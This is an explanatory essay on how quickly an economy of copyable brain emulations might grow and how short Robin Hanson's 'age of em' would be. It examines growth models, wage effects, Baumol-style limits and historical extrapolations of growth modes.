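# How short a transition to digital minds would be, and what would happen to humans just after it

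## Emulated workers, digital minds and what a short transition means

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the signalling of a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody built one that ran cheaply, its owner could copy a trained worker like a file, and the supply of skilled labour would no longer depend on births and schooling. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied the consequences since the 1990s. He thinks the economy would grow far faster than it does now and emulations would take over nearly all work from humans. He thinks the period in which they did so might last only a year or two by the calendar, but would feel like a thousand years or more to most of the emulations.

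### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the definition of emulation that the field still uses. An emulation is a software model built from a scan of a particular brain's fine structure and run on hardware, where it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) lists three technologies that must all be ready: scans that record which cells a brain contains and how they connect, models of how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers that can run those models for every cell fast enough to be useful.

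If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, emulating a brain would require only a database of its parts and a set of local rules, not a theory of how brains produce intelligence. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim is still a hypothesis. In a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list many ingredients that may or may not matter, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits. They also point out that nobody can yet determine what a neuron does from a map of its connections.

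Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system with state x(t) and inputs I moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it gets the same inputs and starts from nearly the same state. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict test, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

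Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that has learned from somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, though, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none. Behaviour is what matters for the economics, because an employer pays for work, and a good enough emulation does the same work as the person it came from. The arguments about labour and growth hold whether or not the emulation also feels anything.

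The technology is far from ready. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, but at that rate mapping the 86 billion or so neurons of a human brain would still cost more than eight trillion dollars.

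Eon Systems claims to have put a complete fruit-fly emulation of over 125,000 neurons into a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026) reviewed later virtual-fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those whose code he could locate never close the loop from sensation to movement. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he thinks it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer in the next few decades, though not in the next few years.

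### Digital minds in general

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether it was copied from a brain or built some other way. Emulations are one kind. Artificial intelligence that does not come from a particular brain, here called ordinary AI, would also count once it was capable enough. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, uses a similarly broad category, "digital people". His central case is an upload much like its human original, but he also includes beings quite unlike us that we might still regard as humanity's descendants. He assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, neither of which is part of the definition of a digital mind.

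A good part of Hanson's reasoning about emulations also applies to ordinary AI, because any software can be copied and run on faster hardware. Emulations would still be different workers, because they arrive with a person's skills, memories and motives. An emulation's inner organisation is too poorly understood to change much, and Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks. Emulations also compete more directly with humans because they are so similar to them. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he argued that machines very different from people leave many jobs that people still do better, while an emulation that beats humans at some jobs probably beats them at most.

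### Copying and changing speed

Copying an emulation means reading the state of its brain model and writing it to a second set of hardware. The copy has the same past as the original, so it needs no childhood or training, and the two minds diverge as their experiences differ.

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for an emulated copy of her, or to lend the copy the price of its hardware. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough, after any loan payments, to find its life worth living. If a few such lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies as long as the pay exceeds the lowest income they would accept for a copy. Each new copy competes for the same contracts, so pay falls towards that minimum. Hanson expects selection to lower the minimum too, because the lawyers who will work for least make the most copies, until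 pay comes near the subsistence wage, which just keeps the worker in existence. For an emulation, that wage mostly covers hardware, energy and cooling.

An emulated mind's speed depends on how fast its computer runs the model. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one rises in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. If so, a mind at 1,000 times human speed (he calls it a "kilo-em") costs about as much per calendar hour as a thousand minds at human speed. But the fast mind does all its thinking in sequence, so a problem that needs ten years of one person's thought would take it less than four days.

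Two measures of time are therefore necessary. Objective time is calendar time, as biological humans live it. Subjective time is time as a digital mind experiences it, and equals objective time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital mind would live through about 83 subjective years (1,000 ÷ 12) in one calendar month, which is roughly a human lifetime.

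Nothing outside the computer speeds up with the mind. A ten-hour flight would feel like more than a year to a kilo-em passenger, and even signal delays become noticeable. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If a human takes a tenth of a second to react, a kilo-em takes a ten-thousandth, and in that time light travels 30 kilometres, enough to go 15 kilometres and back.

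### Hanson's scenario

In *The Age of Em*, emulations become cheap within perhaps a century. Employers favour the most productive emulations, so most wages go to copies of about 1,000 original people. Those wages soon fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. Humans can no longer earn a living and have to retire, though as a group they own enough to get richer quickly. The emulations crowd into a few dense cities and typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, mostly in virtual offices. Many are temporary copies that work for a few hours and then end, or retire to a much slower speed. Output doubles every few weeks. Hanson told MIT IDE that something else may happen after "a year or two", and he does not claim to know what.

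Hanson offers all this as a baseline. He often chose a simple value for a parameter when he could not tell which was most likely, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when the first emulations appear. That assumption now looks doubtful, because ordinary AI already does a good deal of office work and researchers have not yet emulated even a fly's brain. If ordinary AI reaches human level first, the scenario will not happen as written, though the arguments about copying and speed may still apply to whatever arrives instead.

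### Three meanings of "short"

People who call the transition to digital minds short may mean any of three durations, for which Hanson gives quite different figures.

One is how long the switch from human to digital labour takes. In the MIT interview, Hanson said that the change will not come soon, but that once it appears it could happen within five years. The five years refer to how long the switch could take after it starts, even if it starts late.

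Another is the length of the emulation era, the period in which emulations do most of the world's work. His "year or two" refers to this period. Based on the two figures, the switch may well take longer than the era it brings in. Someone who counts from the first useful emulation to the end of the era could get six or seven years, while someone else gets one year from the same scenario.

At the typical speed, a thousand times that of a human, an era of one or two calendar years contains one or two thousand years of subjective experience. An emulation's useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, or about five weeks of calendar time, so about ten careers could follow one another in a year. Even if output doubled every month, an emulation at this speed (a kilo-em) would see it double only once in 83 subjective years, more slowly than people see the world economy double today.

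The conversion holds only for minds that run at that speed. A human would still experience the year as a year, while a retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as under nine hours. We also cannot simply multiply the five-year switch by 1,000, because early emulations would have little reason to run so fast. Hanson noted in 1994 that most of their colleagues would still be human and most of the physical processes they managed would suit human speeds, so the faster hardware might not be worth its price.

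Humans would have only the calendar length of the transition to move their savings or change their laws, because courts and parliaments run on calendar time. The time emulations have to change their values or fight their own wars is the subjective time they experience. In 1994 Hanson expected history to be told from the point of view of fast uploads, who would care little how many days had passed on Earth.

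### How the argument developed

*If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, already discusses copying uploads, running them at different speeds, and falling wages. It doesn't estimate how many calendar years the upload era would last, and says only that it may last a long time "at least subjectively".

Hanson then wrote three papers on growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he asked what it would take for growth to become explosive. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of world output to a series of growth modes, long stretches with a roughly constant doubling time, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he modelled machines that can replace workers as well as assist them. The estimate of a year or two in *The Age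 of Em* comes from extrapolating the historical pattern, which covers only three earlier eras (foraging, farming and industry).

Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that related copies might sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which would make groups of them far better at acting together than any human organisation. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered the later step from emulations to ordinary AI much more capable than any human. *The Age of Em* followed in 2016, with a longer revised edition in 2018. Karnofsky drew on it heavily in 2021, but found it too specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

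Taken together, the scenario makes five claims that can be tested one at a time:

1. An economy that can copy its workers grows faster than one that has to raise and train them.
2. The growth is very fast, with output doubling in weeks or months.
3. Digital workers arrive abruptly, within a few years.
4. The emulation era ends soon by the calendar.
5. Humans come out of it with wealth but little control.

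Some of these claims could be true and others false. Copying might speed up growth a great deal without making output double anywhere near every month. But the claim that the era would be short depends heavily on the fast growth, because Hanson estimates the era's length from how much growth earlier eras contained before the next one began. If output doubled every two years instead of every month, the same amount of growth would take 24 times as long, so a one-year era would last 24 years. The claim about human wealth also assumes that emulations continue to respect what humans own.

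## Why an economy that can copy its workers grows faster

A company can build a factory in a year or two, but raising and training a skilled worker takes about twenty years, and money does little to shorten that. Economies therefore add machines and buildings faster than people, and each new machine has fewer people to run it. A second computer on an office worker's desk helps her less than the first did. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is a large part of why a rich country can't grow much faster just by investing more.

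Copyable workers would remove most of that limit. A factory that makes computers would in effect also make the workers who run on them, so labour could grow as quickly as capital and new machines would always have somebody to operate them. Growth today depends mostly on better technology, but an economy with copyable workers could also grow by building more of everything, until it ran short of things that nobody can manufacture, such as land.

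### Hanson's model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers into the Solow-Swan model, a standard textbook account of how investment and technology make an economy grow. The machine workers could be emulations or any ordinary AI able to do a person's job. Output follows the equation

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Y is output per year and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers of the kind that help people work, and K is all other capital, including buildings, roads and people's education. The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.25, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour.

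Hanson's example sets a at .25, b at .5 and c at .02. Doubling K alone then raises output by 41%, while doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises it by 71%. Output does not double because the exponents add up to .77, not 1. He chose a sum below 1 to keep growth from accelerating without end. One can think of the missing .23 as the part of production that depends on land and other inputs in fixed supply.

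A second equation describes what the economy does with its output:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

People consume C and invest the rest. K′, M′ and U′ are the yearly additions to each kind of capital, and P is the price of a computer. In this model, a machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer, so its price falls just as fast.

Investors put their money wherever it earns most, so in the end every investment earns the same return. A building has to earn the interest rate, but a computer has to earn more because its price drops while the investor owns it. If I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, a computer priced at P must earn (I + p) × P per year. With interest at 5% and prices halving every two years, or falling about 35% a year, a machine worker that costs $100,000 has to earn about $40,000 in its first year. While human workers cost less than that,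 nobody builds the machine and U stays at zero. Once P has fallen far enough, investors build machine workers until the wage equals what the machine has to earn. In this model, the technology for machine workers could exist all along and be too expensive to use, so the transition doesn't have to begin with an invention.

### The growth rate before and after machine workers

Putting these conditions together gives the rate of steady growth. Write t for the growth rate of general technology and n for that of the human population. Without machine workers, output grows at

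g = (t + a×n + c×p) / (1 − b − c)

The numerator adds up the contributions of better technology, more people and cheaper computers, which the model takes as given. Dividing by the denominator magnifies them, because a richer economy buys more capital and the new capital makes it richer still. Hanson assumes that technology grows by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The numerator is then .01 + .25 × .015 + .02 × .347, or .0207, and the denominator is .48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years.

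Once investors build machine workers, the formula becomes

g = (t + (a + c)×p) / (1 − a − b − c)

The top line is now .01 + .27 × .347, or .1036, and the bottom line is .23. Output grows at 45% a year and doubles in about 18 months. (The rate compounds continuously, so after one year output is 57% higher.)

Growth becomes ten times faster for two reasons. Labour used to grow with the human population, at 1.5% a year, but now it benefits from the 35% yearly fall in computer prices, which makes the numerator of the growth formula five times as large. The economy can also now buy more labour as it grows, which cuts the denominator by about half.

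Most of that gain comes from falling computer prices rather than from copying itself. If computer prices stayed constant, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9% a year without machine workers and 4.3% with them. Copying would still raise growth, but few people would call the result a new era. Hanson's tenfold jump therefore requires both workers that can be copied and hardware that keeps getting cheaper at the pace of the late twentieth century.

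The result also depends on how strong the remaining diminishing returns are. When Hanson raises all three exponents by 20% and lowers technology growth to keep the starting point the same, the doubling time with machine workers drops below six months. With the original exponents and a share of .05 reserved for jobs only humans can do, perhaps because customers like being served by a real person, output grows about 31% a year and doubles every 27 months.

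None of these cases comes near a doubling every few weeks. Output that doubles every month grows at a rate of about 830% a year. With a numerator of .1036, the denominator would have to shrink from .23 to about .012 to produce that rate. The exponents would then add up to almost .99, so diminishing returns would practically have to vanish. With the numbers Hanson uses, the model gives doublings in months to years, and his case for anything faster rests mainly on historical growth patterns.

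### When technology improves with experience

In the model so far, technology and computer prices improve at a fixed pace, regardless of the economy's size. Hanson also tries a version in which they improve through practice, or "learning by doing". General technology rises as a power of all the output ever produced, and computer prices fall as a power of all the computers ever made. He chooses the two powers, .23 and .89, so that the model still gives a 16-year doubling time today.

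In this version, more production makes computers cheaper, and cheaper computers raise production. A small shift from human to machine labour can therefore speed up growth a great deal. When the share of output that depends on human labour falls from .25 to .241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. In the version with fixed improvement rates, the same shift shortens it only to 14 years. When the human share falls to .24, steady growth is no longer possible, and the growth rate keeps rising.

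The formula shows why:

g = a×n / (1 − b − φ − c/(1 − ψ))

Here φ is the exponent for general technology and ψ the exponent for computers, while a and c now stand for the shares of production done by people and by computers. With ψ at .89, 1 − ψ is .11, so any share of production that moves to computers is multiplied by about nine. The denominator starts at about .09, so moving one hundredth of production from people to computers reduces it to about zero.

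This is more a warning about the model than a forecast. If a one-point change in automation could make growth accelerate endlessly, it probably would have done so already, given how much work machines have taken over since 1950. Hanson used the version with fixed improvement rates for his main results because it was more cautious. But that version leaves out a real possibility, since an economy that grows ten times faster would presumably also learn faster.

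### Why wages first rise and then fall

Carriages made horses more useful, but cars later replaced horses. Economists would call the carriage a complement to the horse and the car a substitute for it. Hanson uses the comparison to explain how machines could help workers for a long time and eventually lower their wages.

Before machine workers exist, the competitive wage in his model is a fixed fraction of output per person (a × Y/H). Ordinary computers raise output, so they raise wages too. In the worked example, output grows by 4.3% a year and the population by 1.5%, so wages rise by 2.8% a year.

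Once machine workers are worth building, nobody will pay a human more than a machine has to earn for the same job, which is (I + p) × P. In steady growth I and p don't change, so the wage falls as fast as P, the price of computers. In the example, the wage halves every two years while the economy grows at 45% a year.

Labour's total pay keeps rising, but the number of workers rises faster, so each worker earns less. If total pay grows at 45% a year and pay per worker falls at 35%, the number of workers must be growing at about 80% a year, doubling in less than eleven months. Hanson points out that this is Malthus's argument about population, applied to machines. Falling wages would affect people who also own property differently, because owners of capital get richer over the same period.

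If human-only jobs keep a constant .05 share of output, human wages are .05 × Y/H and rise by nearly 30% a year after the transition. So whether wages soar or collapse can depend on whether rich people and prosperous emulations keep spending a twentieth of their income on services from humans, and nobody knows if they would.

In the simplest model, machines go from doing none of the human jobs to being able to do all of them. Hanson therefore adds a range of jobs, ordered by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, up to a border job that costs the same whether a human or a computer does it. The human wage equals the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in that border job. As computers advance, the border moves into jobs where humans have a larger advantage, so human wages can rise even while machine wages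 fall. They can keep rising if the advantage has no upper limit and increases steeply enough from job to job. If the advantage is limited, human wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices.

For emulations an upper limit seems very likely, because they would have the skills of the people they were copied from.

Hanson calculates that machines could take over jobs quickly, going from 25% of job types to 75% in four years. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that output per person grows by 22% a year, and that the human advantage is three times larger at the job three-quarters of the way along the range than at the job a quarter of the way along. Growth of 22% a year is already many times today's rate, so the calculation describes a transition well under way and explains little about how one would begin.

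### The assumptions behind the numbers

Four of the assumptions deserve a closer look, because they affect the result in different ways.

- **Perfect substitution.** Adding H and U means that a machine worker can replace a human one in any job. This is what allows machine labour to lift the limit on growth, and also what drags human wages down to machine wages. The version with many jobs relaxes it only partly.
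- **Instant production.** New factories, computers and workers exist as soon as investors pay for them. This hardly matters when output doubles every 16 years. When it doubles every 18 months, a factory that takes two years to build is already too small on the day it opens.
- **No depreciation.** Nothing wears out. This turns out to be fairly harmless for the growth rate. If capital wore out at a constant rate, machines would have to earn more each year, but the formula for steady growth depends on how fast those earnings change and would stay the same.
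- **Price declines from outside.** Computers get cheaper on schedule, whatever happens in the economy. Hanson regards this as cautious, since faster growth ought to speed up progress. It is less cautious to assume that the decline never slows down, and without the decline most of the acceleration disappears.

Machine workers might arrive even without a further fall in their price, though. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) presents a model, partly inspired by Hanson's, in which the cost of a robot worker stays the same. Human wages rise as the economy grows, as they have for two centuries, until a robot is cheaper than a human worker. So if a machine that can do all human work can be built at some price, however high, growth will eventually make it worth buying.

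Trammell and Korinek, whose review came out in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, also show how fast growth could get without a special decline in computer prices. In the simplest case, machines can do everything, including making more machines, and nothing else is scarce. Output grows as fast as the machines can copy themselves, and growth keeps accelerating if technology keeps raising the number of machines each one can build per year. The review then adds land, which earns 5% of income. Steady growth now equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of production that comes from inputs people cannot build more of. Automation cuts that share from 67% to 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year, and output doubles about every three and a half years.

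That is slower than Hanson's 18 months but still more than ten times the old rate. It is better evidence for the general claim because it doesn't depend on how quickly one product gets cheaper. The 5% is not an extreme guess, since Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and that their share is not clearly rising.

They are less sure than Hanson about wages. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and land is scarce, wages fall to zero in the long run. If robots are perfect substitutes but land isn't scarce, wages stagnate, as they would if a country took in immigrants with the same skills as its own people and built enough capital for everyone. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes and land isn't scarce, wages rise rapidly. Emulations would be near-perfect substitutes, so they would be among the worse cases for wages.

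### Copying researchers

Machine workers could also do research. A company could, for example, make a million copies of the world's best chip designer. But Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone speeds up growth in the whole economy less reliably than automating production does.

Their reason is that ideas get harder to find. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which implies that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year. Suppose machines do the research but production still needs people. A 1% improvement in technology makes the economy 1% larger, which pays for 1% more research machines, which improve technology by another third of a per cent. The next round adds a ninth of a per cent, and so on. Together, the extra rounds add only half a per cent, so the growth rate rises by half and then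 stops rising.

The loop would run away if each round were larger than the one before it, which happens when 1% more research effort gives more than 1% better technology. Trammell and Korinek discuss several reasons why machines might get closer to that point than people do. One applies directly to emulations. Societies that hire more researchers may have to hire less talented ones, but copying the best researchers would avoid this problem. Another study they cite estimates that without this effect, 1% more effort would give about 0.6% better technology, which is still too little to keep the loop from fading. In semiconductors the figure may be about 5%, and in AI software it also seems to be above 1%, so an explosion could start in computing. Those estimates are too high, though, because they ignore help from other industries.

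Adding researchers also can't speed up some research, because one experiment may have to finish before anybody can design the next. Inventors also have to earn their money back, and a new product earns very little if a better one replaces it within days. Both problems would weaken the effect of copied researchers. But automated research could still matter a great deal by helping to automate production sooner, and once both research and production are automated, the models usually give growth that accelerates without limit.

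### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The most serious challenge to Hanson's equations is that the part of the work that is hard to improve often becomes more expensive and takes a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones grow. Hanson's model instead assumes that if machines do 95% of the work very cheaply, the remaining 5% will still take 5% of spending.

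*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds this into a model of automation. For example, suppose machines do 95% of tasks and humans do 5%, and machines then become a thousand times more productive. Under Hanson's assumption, output rises about 700-fold. If tasks are harder to swap for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output rises less than 20-fold, and even infinitely productive machines couldn't raise it further than 20-fold, because the human tasks limit total output. That is fewer than four and a half doublings, after which growth would depend on how fast the last 5% improved.

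History gives some support to this view. If Hanson's assumption were right, growth should have sped up as machines took over more tasks, but as Aghion and colleagues note, American growth was fairly stable through most of the twentieth century. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not visibly sped up. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until they do almost everything. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still get about two-thirds of income because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

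Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. This supports part of Hanson's argument, since the main gain in their account comes from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. In the sectors they study, however, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did, a much smaller gap than the one Hanson took from computer prices. If machine workers got cheaper by only 3% a year, his formula would give growth of about 8%, with output doubling roughly every nine years.

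In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income goes to infinity around 2060, which in practice means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Almost all of the acceleration comes at the end, when machines take over the last few tasks. These numbers are preliminary and depend partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industry had automated in each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

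A model with weak links can still produce fast growth within a few years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat machines as perfect substitutes for people within a task and as complements across tasks. In their most extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, which would double output about every five years. They attach no probability to this scenario and leave out rapid progress in robots.

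Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, co-wrote all three papers, so they are not independent of one another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) makes the same case, observing that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are obviously not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate, which limits the gain from extra transistors.

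An emulation could decide what to calculate. Cheap emulations might therefore remove nearly all the human weak links in mental work at about the same time, so the objection is weaker against them than against ordinary AI that still leaves some tasks to people. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth can keep accelerating if machines can do every task, but they add that some essential inputs may still be hard to improve for physical reasons. A power station, for example, can't exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, however clever or numerous its engineers are. In an economy of emulations, the tasks that held back growth would mostly be physical ones like generating electricity, mining and building factories.

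## Whether output could double every month

An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output most recently doubled in about 19 years, between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's equations for machine workers give doublings in months to years, so he relies on two other arguments for anything faster. The first is that past jumps in growth were so large that another of the same size would cut the doubling time to weeks. The second is that some machines can already make many of their own parts in days.

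### Repeating the jumps of the past

Hanson's paper on growth modes uses 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago. Nobody has production figures for most of that time, so the series is based on population estimates and the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson proposes that a new way of growing begins in a small part of the economy. At first it hardly affects the total, but that part grows faster than the rest, and once it has become the larger part, the whole economy grows at its pace.

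He joins an old mode with output x to a new one with output y by the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. The switch is sharper when *a* is higher and very gradual when *a* is close to zero. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, and in the fit Hanson prefers, *a* is 2.4 for the change from one to the other. Farming and industry complemented each other, and *a* is only 0.094 for that change.

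| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145-fold |

In the industrial era, output doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next speed-up is as large as the one that came with farming, output will double every 1.3 weeks. If it is as large as the one that came with hunting, the doubling time will be 2.1 weeks, and if it matches the one that came with industry, 2.3 weeks.

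The three answers are close together, but the forecasts vary much more if Hanson changes the formula. In a simpler fit, he adds up four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Repeating each of the three jumps between these doubling times gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, one year or four years, and repeating the earlier jump from brain growth to hunting gives about five weeks. The two fits match the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% for the simpler one and 1.7% for the preferred one, but the longest forecast across both is about 160 times the shortest.

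Hanson prefers the first fit because the 58-year mode doesn't correspond to anything obvious in history and seems to be there only to let the curve bend slowly. That is reasonable, but the simpler fit did better when he tested both using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The first fit predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the changeover to industry around 2060.

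Hanson's estimate has also changed over the years. In an early announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version he gave one to two weeks, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In *The Age of Em* he gives one week to one month.

### Problems with the historical estimate

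Three jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and there are only two without the one that compares the size of animal brains with the size of an economy.

The ancient data are poor, but the forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the population estimates. Before 10,000 BC the series has only two points, a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. That growth amounts to 5.6 doublings of about 220,000 years each, almost exactly the doubling time in Hanson's table. If the second population were half as large, the doubling time for hunting would be about 270,000 years, and the shortest forecast would only fall from 1.3 weeks to 1.1. The greater danger is that the number of hunters didn't grow steadily. Hunting would then have no typical doubling time, and we couldn't tell this from two points.

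Hanson concedes in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on early eras are "pretty poor", and turns to archaeology instead. His model implies that human abilities grew smoothly before farming, without a creative explosion 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that support this, including evidence that people made stone-pointed spears some 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. But progress would also have been gradual if there were no separate modes and growth had been speeding up all along.

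The present era's doubling time of 6.3 years is a bigger problem, because nobody has ever seen the world economy double that fast. Hanson treats the observed doubling time of about 15 years as part of a slow changeover to faster growth. In his formula, the economy grows at the average of the old and new rates when its old and new parts are equal, so around 2020 it should have grown by about 5.5% a year. Output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Perhaps only the date of the changeover is wrong, since Hanson found that his fits estimate dates less reliably than growth rates.

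If the industrial doubling time is instead the 19 years people actually experienced, the speed-up from farming to industry was 48-fold. Repeating each of the three jumps in turn then gives a doubling time of about four weeks, six and a half weeks or five months. So if there are growth modes and the next jump is like the earlier ones, history supports a doubling time of anywhere from a week or two to several months. With the simpler fit, it supports up to four years.

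*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether steady growth is exponential. It finds that across countries and periods, productivity (how much an economy produces from given inputs) rises in steps of roughly constant size, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The evidence comes from economies that couldn't copy workers, and total output also depends on how many workers there are, but the finding still undercuts the assumption that an era has one natural doubling time.

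Hanson's theory also implies that the next mode should be visible before it takes over, as a small sector already growing at the new speed. His candidate for the industrial mode was scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy still took around a century to double. His candidate for the next mode is computer hardware, which doubles every one to two years. By his reasoning, the best visible clue suggests that the economy would also double every year or two.

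### One accelerating curve

The same history may contain no modes at all. Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fits world output since 10,000 BC with a single rule in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output and s is a constant. The growth rate is constant if B is zero, but if B is above zero, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates B at .55, with a standard error of .05. At that value, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. His model also includes random shocks, such as epidemics, that raise or lower growth at every moment. Most of the historical record falls close to the middle of the range he predicts. The median date for output to become infinite is 2047.

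Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Growth might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse after using up something essential.

Earlier dates from such curves give little reason for confidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues predicted an infinite human population for 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. The best curve of this kind in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that the date depends on the starting point. Extrapolating from the growth between 1300 and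 1950 would have predicted an infinite economy before the end of the twentieth century.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For thousands of years, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Growth has been roughly constant since then because more output no longer leads to more people. Digital workers would restore the feedback loop, because a richer economy could buy more of them. This seems a better reason to expect faster growth than any growth curve, since it identifies what changed and how that could be reversed, but it doesn't imply any particular doubling time.

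It is still an open question which reading is right. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Benjamin Garfinkel and Roodman for a debate over how well gradual acceleration fits the distant past and how far the data can be trusted. Foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers cleared land and bred better crops, while industrial societies burned fossil fuels and paid people to do research. A single equation with three fixed parameters may be too simple to describe all three. But growth sped up long before the steam engine. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 0. The first three took 1,000 years, about 600 years and 200 years, with the third ending in 1765. A farming mode with a constant doubling time doesn't fit those figures, though Hanson can attribute some of the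 speed-up to a very slow start of industry.

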